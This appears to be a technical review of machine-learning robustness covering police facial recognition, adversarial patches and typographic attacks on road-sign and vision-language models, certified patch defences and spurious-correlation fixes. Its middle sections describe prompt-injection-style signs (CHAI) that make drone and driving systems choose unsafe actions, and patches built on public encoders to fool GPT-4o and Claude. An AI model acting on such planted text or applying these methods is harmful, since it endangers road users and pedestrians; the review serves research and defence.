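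The Home Office's *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023) says that retrospective searches have cut the time needed to identify a suspect from about 14 days to minutes. A search can also clear an innocent suspect sooner if it leads police to the right person.

The arrests are good evidence that live cameras find wanted people, but they do not measure the effect on crime. The Metropolitan Police reported a 10.5% fall in crime in the Croydon area compared with the previous year, though other causes could explain some or all of the fall. The force also said the pilot had produced only one false alert from almost half a million scanned faces, but it had not released the full evaluation when Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reported the figure.

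The low rate of false alerts from live cameras is also weak evidence about the accuracy of retrospective searches, which compare worse images with a far larger database. An officer who stops someone after a live alert can check the person's identity on the spot. Even so, Shaun Thompson, an activist whom police stopped in London after a false alert, says they detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

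### The British government's plan

On 4 November 2026, the UK government announced new laws on police use of the technology. An independent watchdog will monitor police forces and, in extreme cases, be able to seek a court injunction to stop a force from using it. Police will have to use tools that have passed rigorous independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. Police and businesses, including shops, will each have a legal code of practice. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies.

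*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), by the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plan but asks whether the watchdog will have enough resources and how the rules will be enforced on businesses. The bill has not yet gone to Parliament.

The government also plans to replace the algorithm in the national database. In December 2025 it expected the new one to come into use in 2026, but it now says forces can introduce it from 2027. The Home Office describes the replacement as "without bias". It earlier said, more carefully, that police can use the algorithm at settings with no significant variation between groups. Police will therefore still have to choose a suitable threshold, and keep to it even if forces again complain about getting too few leads.

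## Are vision-language models harder to fool?

Vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words, resist some attacks that defeat ordinary sign classifiers. But patches designed for these models work much better than older patches. The models can also read, so a plain written sign can mislead them. Most cars on the road do not run such models, so nearly all the evidence comes from research systems and simulators.

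### How they differ from sign classifiers

The first classifier that Eykholt and colleagues attacked could only label an image as one of 17 road signs, while a vision-language model can give almost any answer. Its image encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model combines these with a written question to produce an answer. Both parts usually learn from very large collections of pictures and text.

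This broad training could help because the data probably included stop signs that were faded, snowy or covered in graffiti, along with text describing their shape and colour. The model can also reason in words before it answers, so it might conclude that a red octagon with "STOP" on it is still a stop sign, whatever else is stuck to it.

The language model receives an image only as numbers from an encoder, commonly CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. If a patch distorts those numbers, the model reasons from a false description of the image. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, warns that adding an image encoder gives attackers substantially more ways to attack the model.

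Vision-language models with only general training can misread road signs. *SignReasoner* (2026) reports that the best of several such models described traffic signs correctly only 68% of the time.

### Tests on altered signs and street scenes

*Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary classifiers with vision-language models on German road signs. The six vision-language models were only 1% to 31% accurate at first, so the researchers trained them further on ordinary sign pictures. They then tested both kinds of model on signs with shadows shaped to cause errors. The table shows two ordinary classifiers and three of the six vision-language models.

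| Model | Type | Normal signs | Shadowed signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small | Classifier | 96.2% | 23.1% |
| YOLOv5-cls | Classifier | 94.9% | 55.8% |
| MobileVLM | Vision-language | 88.2% | 79.6% |
| LLaVA-7B | Vision-language | 95.9% | 80.1% |
| NVILA-8B | Vision-language | 99.0% | 86.0% |

The six vision-language models lost 9 to 16 percentage points, while the classifiers lost 39 and 73. This is good evidence that vision-language models can withstand an attack not seen in training. But the shadow that works best against a classifier may not be the most effective against a vision-language model, so the gap could shrink if attackers designed shadows for these models.

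Speed is an obstacle to using vision-language models in cars. MohajerAnsari and colleagues give 100 milliseconds as a typical limit for a car's perception system. LLaVA-7B took 851 milliseconds per image on a powerful server chip. In that time, a car at 100 km/h travels about 24 metres. The newer NVILA took 80 milliseconds, but the chips in cars have less computing power and memory.

Smaller models may get some of the benefit without running the slow model. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026), small classifiers learned from written descriptions of each sign as well as from pictures. On the German signs, this raised accuracy under shadow attacks by 3 to 13 points. Against printed patches made with the Eykholt group's method, it added only 2 to 5 points to accuracies of 50% to 67%. Learning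 from descriptions therefore seems to help less against stickers than against shadows.

Attacks designed for vision-language models are also much more effective. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PhysPatch*, digitally added patches to 992 street photographs without stop signs to try to make models describe one. Two older patch methods fooled GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 less than 2% of the time. The researchers' own patches fooled GPT-4o 40.3% of the time, GPT-4.1 26.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 14.5%.

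Guo and colleagues had no access to the inner workings of these commercial models, so they designed the patches on publicly available image encoders. They adjusted each patch until the encoders produced similar numbers for the street scene and for a picture of the target. The older patches therefore rarely succeeded partly because they didn't suit the models.

### Misleading words in a picture

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Researchers call this a typographic attack. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), on household robots, credits Goh's team with first describing the effect.

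CLIP converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers, then chooses the caption whose numbers are closest to the picture's. Because CLIP learned from pictures that often contained writing, a written word can move a picture's numbers towards those of the matching caption. An attacker can therefore fool CLIP with only a pen, without searching for a pattern or knowing the network's weights.

*SCAM* (2025) tested 99 models on 1,162 photographs of objects beside misleading words. The words reduced accuracy by 26% on average. Models built on larger language models were less vulnerable, even though they understood the text better. This suggests that a model can learn not to confuse an object with the words beside it, although the attack still worked on leading models of the time.

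### Written commands to drones and vehicles

A written sign can also contain a command. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether signs could change the decisions of systems that use a vision-language model to choose an action. One system chose a roof for a drone's emergency landing, another helped a drone find a particular police car, and a third, DriveLM, chose a car's next manoeuvre. The researchers ran each system with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download.

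The signs were designed using one set of images and tested on another. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, with and without a sign.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

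InternVL often made the unsafe choice even without a sign, so its results overstate the signs' effect. In the driving task, the signs raised its rate of unsafe choices by only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it was better at reading.

Most of this work used digital images. The two drone tasks used simulated scenes, and the driving task used real street photographs with signs added by computer. A drone that had always chosen the safe roof landed on the unsafe one in 92% of simulated flights.

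The physical test used a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle blocking its path. GPT-4o wrongly generated an instruction to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a printed sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with a sign nearby. InternVL made the same error in 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1% of cases, respectively. The researchers did not test a full-size car.

Reasoning did not reliably prevent these errors. In one example, GPT-4o mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision in its explanation, but still told the vehicle to go ahead because of the sign.

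Some simple signs failed, and the researchers assumed that an attacker could test signs on the model beforehand and knew the instructions its operators had given it. They also tested models from 2024, so the success rates may not apply to current ones.

Burbano and colleagues propose three defences but leave testing them to future work. Filters could check the image for suspicious text or the model's output for injected instructions. Developers could train models to resist signs that carry such instructions. Researchers could adapt methods that prove that patches of limited size cannot change a prediction.

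A car that ignored all writing would not obey a road worker's handwritten sign. Accepting instructions only from known people might work in a home but not on a public street. Burbano and colleagues conclude that a system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and task.

### Patches against driving models

Patches without a readable command can also mislead driving systems built on vision-language models. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested three research systems, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in a driving simulator. In one scene, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the car accelerate towards a pedestrian on a crossing, and in the other, a patch on a billboard was meant to make it turn right into a concrete barrier.

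With the patches, the systems recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of video frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without them. The errors lasted 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row on average, or roughly three to four seconds, as the frames were half a second apart. A safeguard that only filters out momentary mistakes would probably not catch them.

The same team also tested transfer attacks in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025). The table gives success rates in the pedestrian scene.

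| Patch designed on | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Every patch kept at least 73% of its original success rate when the researchers moved it to another system, and the billboard results were similar. Combining the three systems' predictions helped somewhat, but the attacks still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time. Fernandez and colleagues attribute 77% to 82% of each system's vulnerability to its image encoder. Encoders trained in similar ways may share weaknesses even when the language models differ, which could explain why the patches transferred so well.

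These rates are much higher than those for stickers on production cars, but the tests on the driving models made the attacker's task easier. The researchers designed and tested the patches in the same two simulated scenes, with five runs per combination, and did not print them. High transfer between three open research models is only weak evidence about commercial systems, whose encoders and safeguards may differ more.

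### Spurious cues and longer reasoning

Vision-language models also rely on spurious cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) compared their accuracy on images with and without misleading cues. It also tested whether asking the models to reason step by step would help.

| Model | No misleading cue | Misleading cue | Misleading cue, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.5% | 42.9% | 48.4% |
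| Llama 3.2 11B | 69.6% | 29.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.2% | 41.8% | 48.8% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, which the researchers call insignificant, and most of the gap remained. A prompt written to counter spurious cues helped moderately. The researchers conclude that prompting alone is unlikely to solve the problem in general.

Step-by-step reasoning also helped GPT-4o only slightly when part of a sign was covered. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) covered up to 90% of the picture for 30 UK traffic signs and scored the model's descriptions out of 10. The average score was 4.94 with a direct question and 5.33 with step-by-step reasoning. Dividing the work among three specialised copies of the model, which passed their results along, lowered the average to 3.41.

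Newer models are much better, but many of their errors are still on simple visual questions. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) contains 2,876 questions that three people each answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, solved 65.6% of them within three tries, but only 27.5% of the counting questions. The researchers removed questions that models found easy, so these scores exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use.

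*Humanity's First Exam*, released the same month, measures how consistently models answer easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants, and asked 18 models each question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. People were right 91% of the time on the original question from each group, so the best models were not worse than people overall.

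The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The top five models averaged 86%, and GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%. Its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have given only about 70% if its errors had occurred at random, but they were concentrated on a few questions.

Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In a separate comparison using a wider set of questions, people did best on the visual ones and the models did worst.

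Extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. A likely reason is that more reasoning can't restore visual details that the encoder didn't capture.

Better models can still narrow the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on the visual tasks, compared with 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra. But the questions contained no adversarial patches, so the higher score is not evidence that the newer model would resist one.

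## Can training make a network resistant to stickers?

Training can make a network more resistant to stickers, but not immune. The best-known method, adversarial training, mainly protects against faint changes across a whole picture, and it usually makes the network less accurate on ordinary pictures. Developers can protect better against stickers by training a network to recognise partly covered pictures, then checking whether its answer changes as different parts are covered. In a November 2026 experiment, this method guaranteed the right label for up to 60% of traffic sign pictures, provided the attacker used a single small square patch.

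### Adversarial training

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats adversarial training as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the allowed change to an image that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to adjust the network's weights so that the loss stays low even after that change:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the weights, x for a training image and y for its correct label. δ is the change to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. L is the loss, and E means the average over the training images. Ordinary training minimises the same average without the inner step, using only the unaltered image x.

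Developers can't solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so they approximate it with an attack. The simplest is the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps that each raise the loss, and moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. If the limit is 4 brightness levels and each step is 2, a pixel that starts at 100 can reach 104 in two steps, and a third step upwards leaves it at 104. Developers then train the network to label the altered image correctly, and repeat the process with new attacks as the weights change.

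Each attack step requires an extra forward and backward pass through the network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes four ImageNet models whose training used three attack steps per image. That takes roughly four times as much computation as ordinary training on the same images. Three of the models also went through the training data 300 times.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

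*RobustBench*, a public benchmark, tests models with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared all 186 of *RobustBench*'s adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model on each of three datasets, including CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. The limit is the most an attack may change any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

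| Dataset | Limit | Robust model, normal images | Robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

An ordinary network's accuracy under such attacks is often close to zero, so the gain is large. The last column overstates the loss of accuracy on normal images, because the best ordinary models often have more powerful designs. When Bunzel compared models of the same design, the robust ones were less accurate on normal images by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. With a loss of 8.5 points, a system that classified 10,000 pictures a day would make 850 more errors daily, even if nobody attacked it.

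Robust training reduces accuracy on normal images less than it used to. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% accuracy on these images, and those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%. The newest model in the benchmark dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

### Why this protection may not extend to stickers

The training protects against the changes in S, which usually don't include stickers. In the ImageNet test, S contains every change that moves each pixel value by at most 4 levels. A sticker leaves most of the picture unchanged but can change the pixel values it covers by up to 255 levels.

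A small change to every pixel and a sticker covering a few pixels can alter a picture by similar total amounts. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so moving each by 4 levels changes the picture by about 602,000 levels. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers only 2% of the picture, but can change its 3,072 values by up to about 783,000 levels. Training on small changes to every pixel shows the network only pictures very close to the originals, so the network never trains on a bright, unfamiliar object in one place. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that this kind of training protects mainly against the types of attack used in training.

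Developers can instead put patches in S and train the network on them. This makes the inner problem harder, because the worst patch could be anywhere in the picture and its contents can vary too. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels fits into a picture of this size in 37,249 positions. In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work that trained networks on rectangular adversarial patches, but caution that such defences remain vulnerable to attacks not used in training.

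More varied training data may also help, but the evidence is weak. In *Off the Rails* (June 2026), Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues attacked four research planners, which use camera images to choose a car's path from a fixed list. The digital attack changed each pixel value in the front camera's image by at most 8 levels, and the patch attack added a simulated patch to another vehicle in the scene. The table shows how much each attack reduced a combined score for safety and comfort.

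| Planner | Digital changes | Patch, one drive | Patch, all drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 60.0% | 18.5% | 13.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 80.1% | 15.2% | 2.9% |
| GTRS-Aug | 72.9% | 10.2% | 7.4% |
| GTRS-Dense | 39.8% | 26.2% | 3.3% |

On the single drive, the patch reduced GTRS-Aug's performance the least. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that augmentation, which adds artificially varied images to the training data, partly protected it. But across all drives, GTRS-Aug's performance fell more than that of two of the other three planners did. The single drive also seems to have included only about a dozen scenes, since every collision rate reported for it is a multiple of one-twelfth.

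The digital attack raised GTRS-Aug's collision rate from 9.5% to 45.0%. It had an advantage over the patch attack because the researchers designed new digital changes for each image, whereas one patch had to work in every scene. They did not print any of the patches.

### Why many defences failed when attackers adapted

Many published defences seemed to work until someone designed an attack specifically for them. Often, the defence had disrupted the usual attack's calculations without making the network much harder to fool.

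For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network processes the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the scores, so an attack that measures how tiny changes affect the loss fails because the measurements don't show which changes would help. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can take the measurements on the network without it, then make changes just large enough to push pixels to a different multiple. An attacker could also use a transfer attack, or try many changes and keep those that lower the correct label's score.

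A fair test therefore has to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Testers should attack the whole system, including any step that cleans up the image, and let the attack run long enough to succeed. They should also include attacks that don't depend on measuring the effect of tiny changes. AutoAttack combines attacks that use the network's inner workings with attacks that don't. According to *RobustBench*, a large study found that it was a harder test than almost all the original ones. The benchmark's organisers also invite outsiders to submit attacks adapted to particular defences, because developers might tune new defences to resist only AutoAttack.

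Even adapted tests have missed weaknesses that other researchers later found. When one attack fails, a better one may still succeed. A certified defence avoids this problem because it comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the network's answer.

### How PatchCleanser guarantees an answer

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a certified defence that works with any image classifier. It covers parts of the picture with blank squares, called masks, and compares the classifier's predictions. The defender doesn't need to know what the patch looks like or where it is, but must assume a maximum size.

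The masks must be large enough and close enough together for at least one to cover the whole patch, wherever it is. If the patch is p pixels wide and each mask starts s pixels after the last, the masks must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch and masks that start 33 pixels apart therefore require masks at least 64 pixels wide. At that width, neighbouring masks overlap by 31 pixels, so a patch that starts inside one mask and extends past its end lies entirely within the next. A grid of 36 such masks, six across and six down, is enough to cover a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

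The defence then works as follows:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks separately and record the classifier's 36 answers. If they all agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each answer that differs from the most common one. Keep the mask that produced it and add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If the answer stays the same every time, return it. Otherwise, discard it.
3. If no answer passes this test, return the most common answer from the first step.

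Researchers check whether a clean, labelled test image has a guarantee by applying every possible pair of masks to it, including each mask paired with itself, which makes 666 combinations. If the classifier is right every time, no single patch within the size limit can make the defence return a wrong label for that image.

If a picture of a stop sign passes this check and an attacker then adds a patch, at least one mask will cover the patch completely. With that mask in place, the picture is identical to the clean picture with the same mask, so the classifier labels it "stop sign". The 36 outputs therefore can't all be the same wrong label.

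If a wrong label is in the minority, one of the second masks will cover the patch and change the answer to "stop sign", so the defence discards the wrong label. If a wrong label is the most common answer, "stop sign" is in the minority, and the mask that covers the patch passes the second test because the classifier was right with every pair of masks on the clean picture. The defence returns "stop sign" in either case. This proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier and the defence.

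### How many images get the guarantee?

Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of ImageNet test images against one square patch covering 2% of the image. The best earlier defence they tested certified 26.0%. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 84.8% to 83.9%. The other 37.9% of images have no guarantee, though the network would not necessarily misclassify them under attack.

A 2% patch is quite small, about 11 cm across on a 75 cm wide sign that fills the picture. The certified share fell to 20.5% for a patch covering a quarter of the picture. An attacker can also use more than one sticker, as Eykholt and colleagues did against object detectors. Of 500 test images, Xiang and colleagues certified 63.2% against one 2% patch, but 45.8% against two 1% patches.

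The repeated checks are also slow. With 36 masks, the defence took an average of 672 milliseconds per image, above the 100 milliseconds that MohajerAnsari and colleagues give as a typical limit for a car. Using fewer, larger masks reduced this to 79 milliseconds but cut the certified share to 44.3%, because larger masks hide more of the object. Running the checks on several chips at once would save time.

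Training can raise the certified share by making the classifier better at recognising partly covered objects. PatchCleanser trained its classifier on images with two randomly placed squares blanked out. Saha and colleagues instead searched for masks that gave the classifier a high loss and trained it on images covered by them, much as adversarial training does with pixel changes. Their method raised the certified share of ImageNet images from 58.1% to 62.3% for a 3% patch.

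*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified share of 75.5% for a 2% patch, using only one round of masks. In its main tests, the masks cover every possible patch six times. If the answers disagree, the method returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the most common label if there is none. The proofs show that the masks cover every patch, but not that this voting rule always works, so the 75.5% figure is not a reliable guarantee. For example, if the correct label came from the six masks covering the patch and one other mask, it would appear seven times, and the method could then return a wrong label that appears more often.

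### Guarantees for traffic signs

Traffic signs are harder to certify because a mask can hide the small symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. In November 2026, Saxena, Verma and colleagues, in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 pictures of German signs, assuming one patch covering 2.4% of the picture. A small network with ordinary training misread about 3% of signs when the mask was near the edge, but 50% to 59% when it was over the centre. None of the 651 speed limit pictures received a guarantee.

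The researchers then covered every training picture with a random pair of the defence's own masks, favouring masks near the centre.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on clean signs, with defence | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% |
| Small network | With masks | 93.2% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50 | With masks | 93.7% | 60.0% |

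The improvement is large, but the comparison overstates the new method's advantage. PatchCleanser's developers had already recommended training on partly blanked-out pictures, and Saxena and colleagues compared their method with a version without that training. Some signs may be impossible to certify with these masks, because training can't teach a network to read a number that the masks hide completely.

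When the researchers added adversarial patches to the pictures, the defended ResNet-50 was right 85.7% of the time. That figure is less informative than the certified 60.0%, because they had designed the patches to fool the undefended network. An attacker who adapted to the defence might fool the network more often, but could not change its answer for the certified pictures. All the patches were digital, but the guarantee would also apply to a printed patch that stayed within the size limit and left the rest of the picture unchanged.

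### Can a car tell whether a picture is safe?

These percentages describe clean test pictures with known labels. A car has neither a clean copy of the scene nor the correct label, so it can't run the same check on its camera's pictures. It could instead check whether all the masked predictions agree with the unmasked one. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that a picture with a successful patch always fails this check if the clean version would have passed. The mask that covers the patch restores the right answer, which disagrees with the wrong answer for the unmasked picture.

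Zhou and colleagues' own method applies up to four masks at once and can certify some pictures that already contain a patch. With a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, or 0.5% of the picture, it certified the correct label for 35.1% of the ImageNet pictures on which the patch had fooled the unprotected classifier. *PatchCURE* (2023), a related defence designed to use less computation, certified none of them. With a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, the share certified by Zhou and colleagues' method fell to 24.8%. Their guarantee also holds only if the picture contains at most one patch within the stated size limit, and a car cannot confirm that from the picture alone.

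## Can training stop a network relying on spurious cues?

Training can greatly reduce a network's reliance on a spurious cue if developers know the cue and have some pictures in which it is misleading. On Waterbirds, the best methods raise worst-group accuracy from about 75% to more than 90%. The gains are smaller and less reliable when a network uses several cues, when nobody has identified the cue, or when the groups consist of people.

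The methods differ mainly in how many group labels they need. A group label records both the right answer and the cue, for example "waterbird, on land". Someone usually has to add these labels by hand, which is expensive for a large dataset.

### With a group label for every picture

The simplest remedy is to balance the data. The largest group in Waterbirds has 3,498 training pictures and the smallest has 56, so a developer could keep 56 from each of the four groups. That would leave only 224 of the 4,795 pictures. Reweighting keeps every picture but gives those from small groups more weight in the loss.

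Sagawa and colleagues used a different approach, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. Let L_g(θ) be the average loss on group g for a network with weights θ, and let p_g be that group's share of the training pictures. The two objectives are:

ordinary training: minimise over θ the sum of p_g × L_g(θ) over all groups

group DRO: minimise over θ the largest L_g(θ)

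Suppose 95% of the pictures follow the usual pattern, 5% are exceptions, and the network could learn any of three rules.

| Rule | Loss on usual pictures | Loss on exceptions | Average loss | Average with equal group weights | Highest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.195 | 1.05 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.208 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

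Because there are so few exceptions, ordinary training favours rule A, which does very badly on them. Weighting the groups equally favours rule B, and group DRO favours rule C.

With the usual training settings, group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA. The task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men were the rarest group. The networks had memorised the exceptions, so the loss was close to zero for every group and group DRO had almost no loss left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this by stopping training early or strongly penalising large weights. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% for group DRO and 25.0% for ordinary training.

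They also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of pictures in the group and C is a constant, because networks memorise small groups more easily. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the smallest Waterbirds group and 0.03 for the largest. The added term raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### With a few group labels

Another method takes much less computation because it retrains only the network's last layer. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer uses a weighted sum of them to choose an answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network in the ordinary way, discarded its last layer, and trained a new one on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group.

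Suppose a network has one feature for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. If the last layer gives the bird a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 2, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the network classifies it as a landbird. Retraining on balanced data, where the background doesn't help predict the answer, might change the weights to 2 and 0.1. The same picture then scores 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, and the network classifies it correctly.

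Retraining only the last layer can work only if the earlier layers have already learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by showing networks birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds pictures had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% on the grey ones. Another network, trained on pictures in which the background always matched the bird, scored 38.4% on the ordinary pictures and 94% on the grey ones. Both networks had learned to recognise the bird but gave its features too little weight.

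These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which may have taught them to recognise birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results with networks trained from scratch on artificial images. Each image had an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. Some networks got every image in their worst group wrong, yet a new last layer could recover the harder feature. The new layer failed when the digit always matched the answer in training and the other half showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than a digit. So the earlier finding that networks ignore complex features is only partly right, because a network can represent a feature without using it much.

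### Without group labels for training

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used a network's mistakes to find the exceptions. A briefly trained network relies heavily on the background, so it tends to misclassify birds in unusual places. The researchers trained one network briefly, listed the training pictures it got wrong, and then trained a second network on all the pictures, repeating the listed ones many times.

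On Waterbirds, the list included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. This group made up 19% of the list but only 1.2% of the training pictures. When the researchers replaced each listed picture with another from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so the method seems to work by restoring the balance between groups.

Developers still need some group labels to choose how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the examples it got wrong. Liu and colleagues chose these settings using worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. When they used average accuracy instead, the method scored 62.5% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 40.6% in CelebA, both lower than with ordinary training. About 119 labelled validation pictures were enough for Waterbirds, but half that number was not.

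Kirichenko and colleagues compared the methods' worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Pictures that need group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Balanced subset | Training and validation sets | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% |

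In separate tests by Sagawa and colleagues, reweighting scored 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. All these gains came with lower average accuracy. On CelebA, average accuracy was 95.3% with ordinary training, 91.3% with last-layer retraining and 88.0% with Just Train Twice.

### Do the gains hold in other tests?

Later comparisons are less favourable. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 methods on 12 datasets with no group labels for training or for choosing settings. Without those labels, methods designed to balance groups could balance only the answers, such as "healthy" and "ill". The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of the methods on Waterbirds and two collections of chest X-rays.

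| Method | Waterbirds | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 41.7% | 68.6% |
| Balancing the answers | 70.0% | 74.3% | 67.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 60.4% | 64.9% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 74.7% | 67.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.0% | 75.8% | 67.1% |

On CheXpert, balancing the answers alone worked almost as well as the best method in the table, so most of the gain probably did not come from removing a spurious cue. On MIMIC-CXR, none of these methods beat ordinary training. The methods also did not help with kinds of picture that were absent from the training data.

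Developers who have no group labels can choose a model by its accuracy on the class it gets wrong most often. Its worst-group accuracy is then on average only 1.8 points lower than that of the best available choice, compared with 15 points lower if they choose by overall accuracy.

More recent results also vary widely. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) reports that group DRO, Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 62.3% to only 72–75%, though the gains on CelebA were large. In *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026), Just Train Twice lowered the AUC on two collections of chest X-rays by 2.8 and 3.6 points. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that last-layer retraining could help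 the worst group in medical images but left networks susceptible to spurious cues.

Reliance on a spurious cue is much harder to correct when few training pictures are exceptions to the pattern. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gave most of its networks only 800 training pictures, with 8 in each of the rare groups, and 200 validation pictures, with 2 in each. In one test, networks were trained to detect cancer in tissue slides from two hospitals whose images differed in colour. Worst-group accuracy rose from 9.2% to 23.0% with last-layer retraining and to 53.9% with group DRO. In another, a watermark usually indicated whether a celebrity was smiling, and group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%.

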